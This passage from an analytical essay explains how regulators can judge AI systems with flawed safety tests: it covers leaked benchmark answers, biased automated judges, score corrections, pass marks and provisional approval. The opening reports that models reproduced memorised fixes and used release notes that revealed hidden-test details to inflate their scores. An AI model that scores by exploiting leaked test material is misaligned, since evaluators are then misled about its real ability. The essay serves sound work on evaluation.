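The answers had also leaked into training data, because the problems came from public code that many developers train models on. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to release notes that mentioned a parameter the hidden tests required.

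The two faults made each other worse. An unfair test fails a system that works out its own correct solution but passes one that remembers the expected answer. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen, and stopped reporting them.

Secret tests reduce the risk of leaks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, that evaluates models on data developers cannot see. But secrecy also leaves fewer outsiders able to find faulty items. A regulator with a secret test should therefore have independent experts examine the items that strong systems repeatedly fail, as OpenAI did. For a safety test, they should also examine the items that every system passes.

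### Error bars and automated judges

Standards for reporting uncertainty in AI tests are still developing. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes between accuracy on the exact questions in a test and accuracy on all questions of that kind. A regulator can measure the refusal rate on its 400 requests almost exactly by asking each one many times, but no amount of repetition removes the uncertainty about the rate on similar requests. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on the test's own questions without evidence that they differ in general.

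NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, using results from 22 AI models on three tests. This method can give narrower error bars if its assumptions hold, and it can help identify faulty questions. But it does not correct for a judge that marks answers wrongly.

Recent comparisons suggest that such mistakes can be large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that models gave while under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did slightly better than guessing. This probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary tests, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that most judges recognise. Still, people considered 78% of those flagged answers harmless. If the same were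 true of a 400-request test with 40 flagged answers, only about nine would be harmful. The system would score 90%, but its true refusal rate would be about 98%, assuming the judge missed no harmful answers.

A high rate of agreement with people can hide this kind of bias. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for AI models that process audio, compared its judge with people on 500 answers. They agreed on 90.8%, but the judge flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers as unsafe and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. With those error rates, a developer whose system refuses 95% of dangerous requests should expect a score of about 82%. Unless the pass mark is adjusted for this bias, using such a judge would protect the public but fail nearly every honest developer.

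Agreement can also be high because nearly all the verdicts are the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that one judge's safety verdicts matched in 98.7% of comparisons between translations of the same answers about regulated subjects. But its agreement score was only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A judge's error rates can also change with the material. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested safety judges on Chinese questions and found that none was best on every measure. After the researchers reworded the questions, conflicts with the reference labels rose in 45 of 49 judge-category pairs. Those labels came partly from AI models, with experts checking samples, so some conflicts may come from errors in the labels.

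If a regulator knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the score. Let a be the share of refusals that the judge recognises and b the share of harmful answers that it wrongly passes. Lee and colleagues use the standard correction

true refusal rate = (score − b)/(a − b).

For the judge that passes every refusal and half of the harmful answers, a score of 95% is corrected to (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5, or 90%. In practice, the regulator has to estimate a and b by having people grade some of the answers too, and dividing by a − b magnifies any error in those estimates.

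The table gives the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, for a system that refuses 95% of requests, when people have graded 200 random answers and the judge has graded an unlimited number.

| Method | Judge wrong on 10% of refusals and 30% of harmful answers | Judge wrong on 1% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the 200 human grades | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct the judge's score | 3.7 | 0.8 |
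| Start from the human grades and adjust them using the judge | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The regulator would do better to ignore the poor judge than to correct its score. Prediction-powered inference, the method in the last row, avoids this problem by giving a poor judge little weight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also found that this method was more reliable than the correction when judges were weak. However, the method needs human grades for each system the regulator tests.

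A judge's error rates can differ between systems, so reusing rates measured on one system for others can misrank them. Fiedler found that when one judge graded biology answers from two models, a − b was 0.18 for the first model and 0.53 for the second. In one comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In a safety contest, the same mistake could give the premium to the less safe system.

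Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to set a pass mark when a regulator has only estimated the judge's error rates. They widen the margin to allow for errors in those estimates as well as in the score. Suppose the better judge in the table grades 10,000 answers, and a system exactly at 95% should pass no more than 5% of the time. If the regulator knew the error rates exactly, it could require a corrected score of about 95.4%. With estimates from 200 human grades, it must require about 96.4%. A system at 97% then fails roughly a quarter of the time, instead of almost never.

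### Deciding with a test that may be wrong

A regulator that doubts its test can set a stricter pass mark, let less depend on the result, require a second test or make its first approval provisional. The table applies each response to the drug example with a false-pass rate of 3%. It assumes an effective drug initially has an 80% chance of passing.

| Response | Expected gain with an ineffective drug | Expected gain with an effective drug |
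|---|---|---|
| No change | $20 million | $790 million |
| Stricter pass mark, which cuts false passes to 0.8% | −$2 million | about $613 million |
| Approval for a smaller market, worth $300 million | −$1 million | $230 million |
| Two different tests, each costing $10 million | −$5 million | $620 million |
| Provisional approval | about −$2.1 million | about $725 million |

All four responses deter companies with ineffective drugs, but they also cost honest companies money. The stricter pass mark lowers an effective drug's chance of approval from 80% to about 62%, and it keeps out bad products only if they would otherwise pass narrowly. If a test contains no requests in other languages, a system that is unsafe only in those languages may score close to 100%, and raising the pass mark won't keep it out.

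A margin for the worst case can be especially hard on safe AI developers. Suppose the regulator knows only that its judge passes between 0% and 50% of harmful answers. To exclude systems below 95%, it must set the pass mark at 97.5%, plus a guard band for noise. If the judge is in fact accurate, a developer at 97% will almost always fail a long test. Setting fines for the worst case is also expensive for honest claimants. In the earlier audit example, a fine of $200 million would deter lying under either pair of error rates. But if the test turned out to have the better pair, an honest claimant would expect to lose $5 million instead of $1.25 million.

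Reducing the stakes is simple and does not require the regulator to know what is wrong with the test. But it is the response that hurts honest companies the most here, because they lose most of the reward even if they pass. A smaller reward also gives companies less reason to make their systems safer.

The figures for two tests assume that an ineffective drug that passes one has an even chance of passing the other, and that the results for an effective drug are independent. The second test is much less useful if it shares the first one's flaws. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, so adding a second automated judge may achieve little. A regulator would gain more by combining an automated test with a test by human experts or with checks on real use, though honest developers would pay for both and could fail either.

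Provisional approval costs honest companies least in this example. It lets a company earn $100 million in the first year and the remaining $900 million only after a review that catches 80% of ineffective drugs. An honest company that discounts future money at 10% a year loses mainly from the delay. If the review wrongly rejects 5% of effective drugs, the expected gain falls further, to about $692 million. The review has to be better than the original test, so it should rely on new evidence, such as incidents during the first year.

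The main danger is that an unsafe product can do harm before the review. This may be acceptable for a system that sometimes gives poor financial advice, but not for one that might help someone make a weapon. In the second case, the regulator could limit provisional approval to a small group of vetted customers, although an honest developer might then earn very little until the review.
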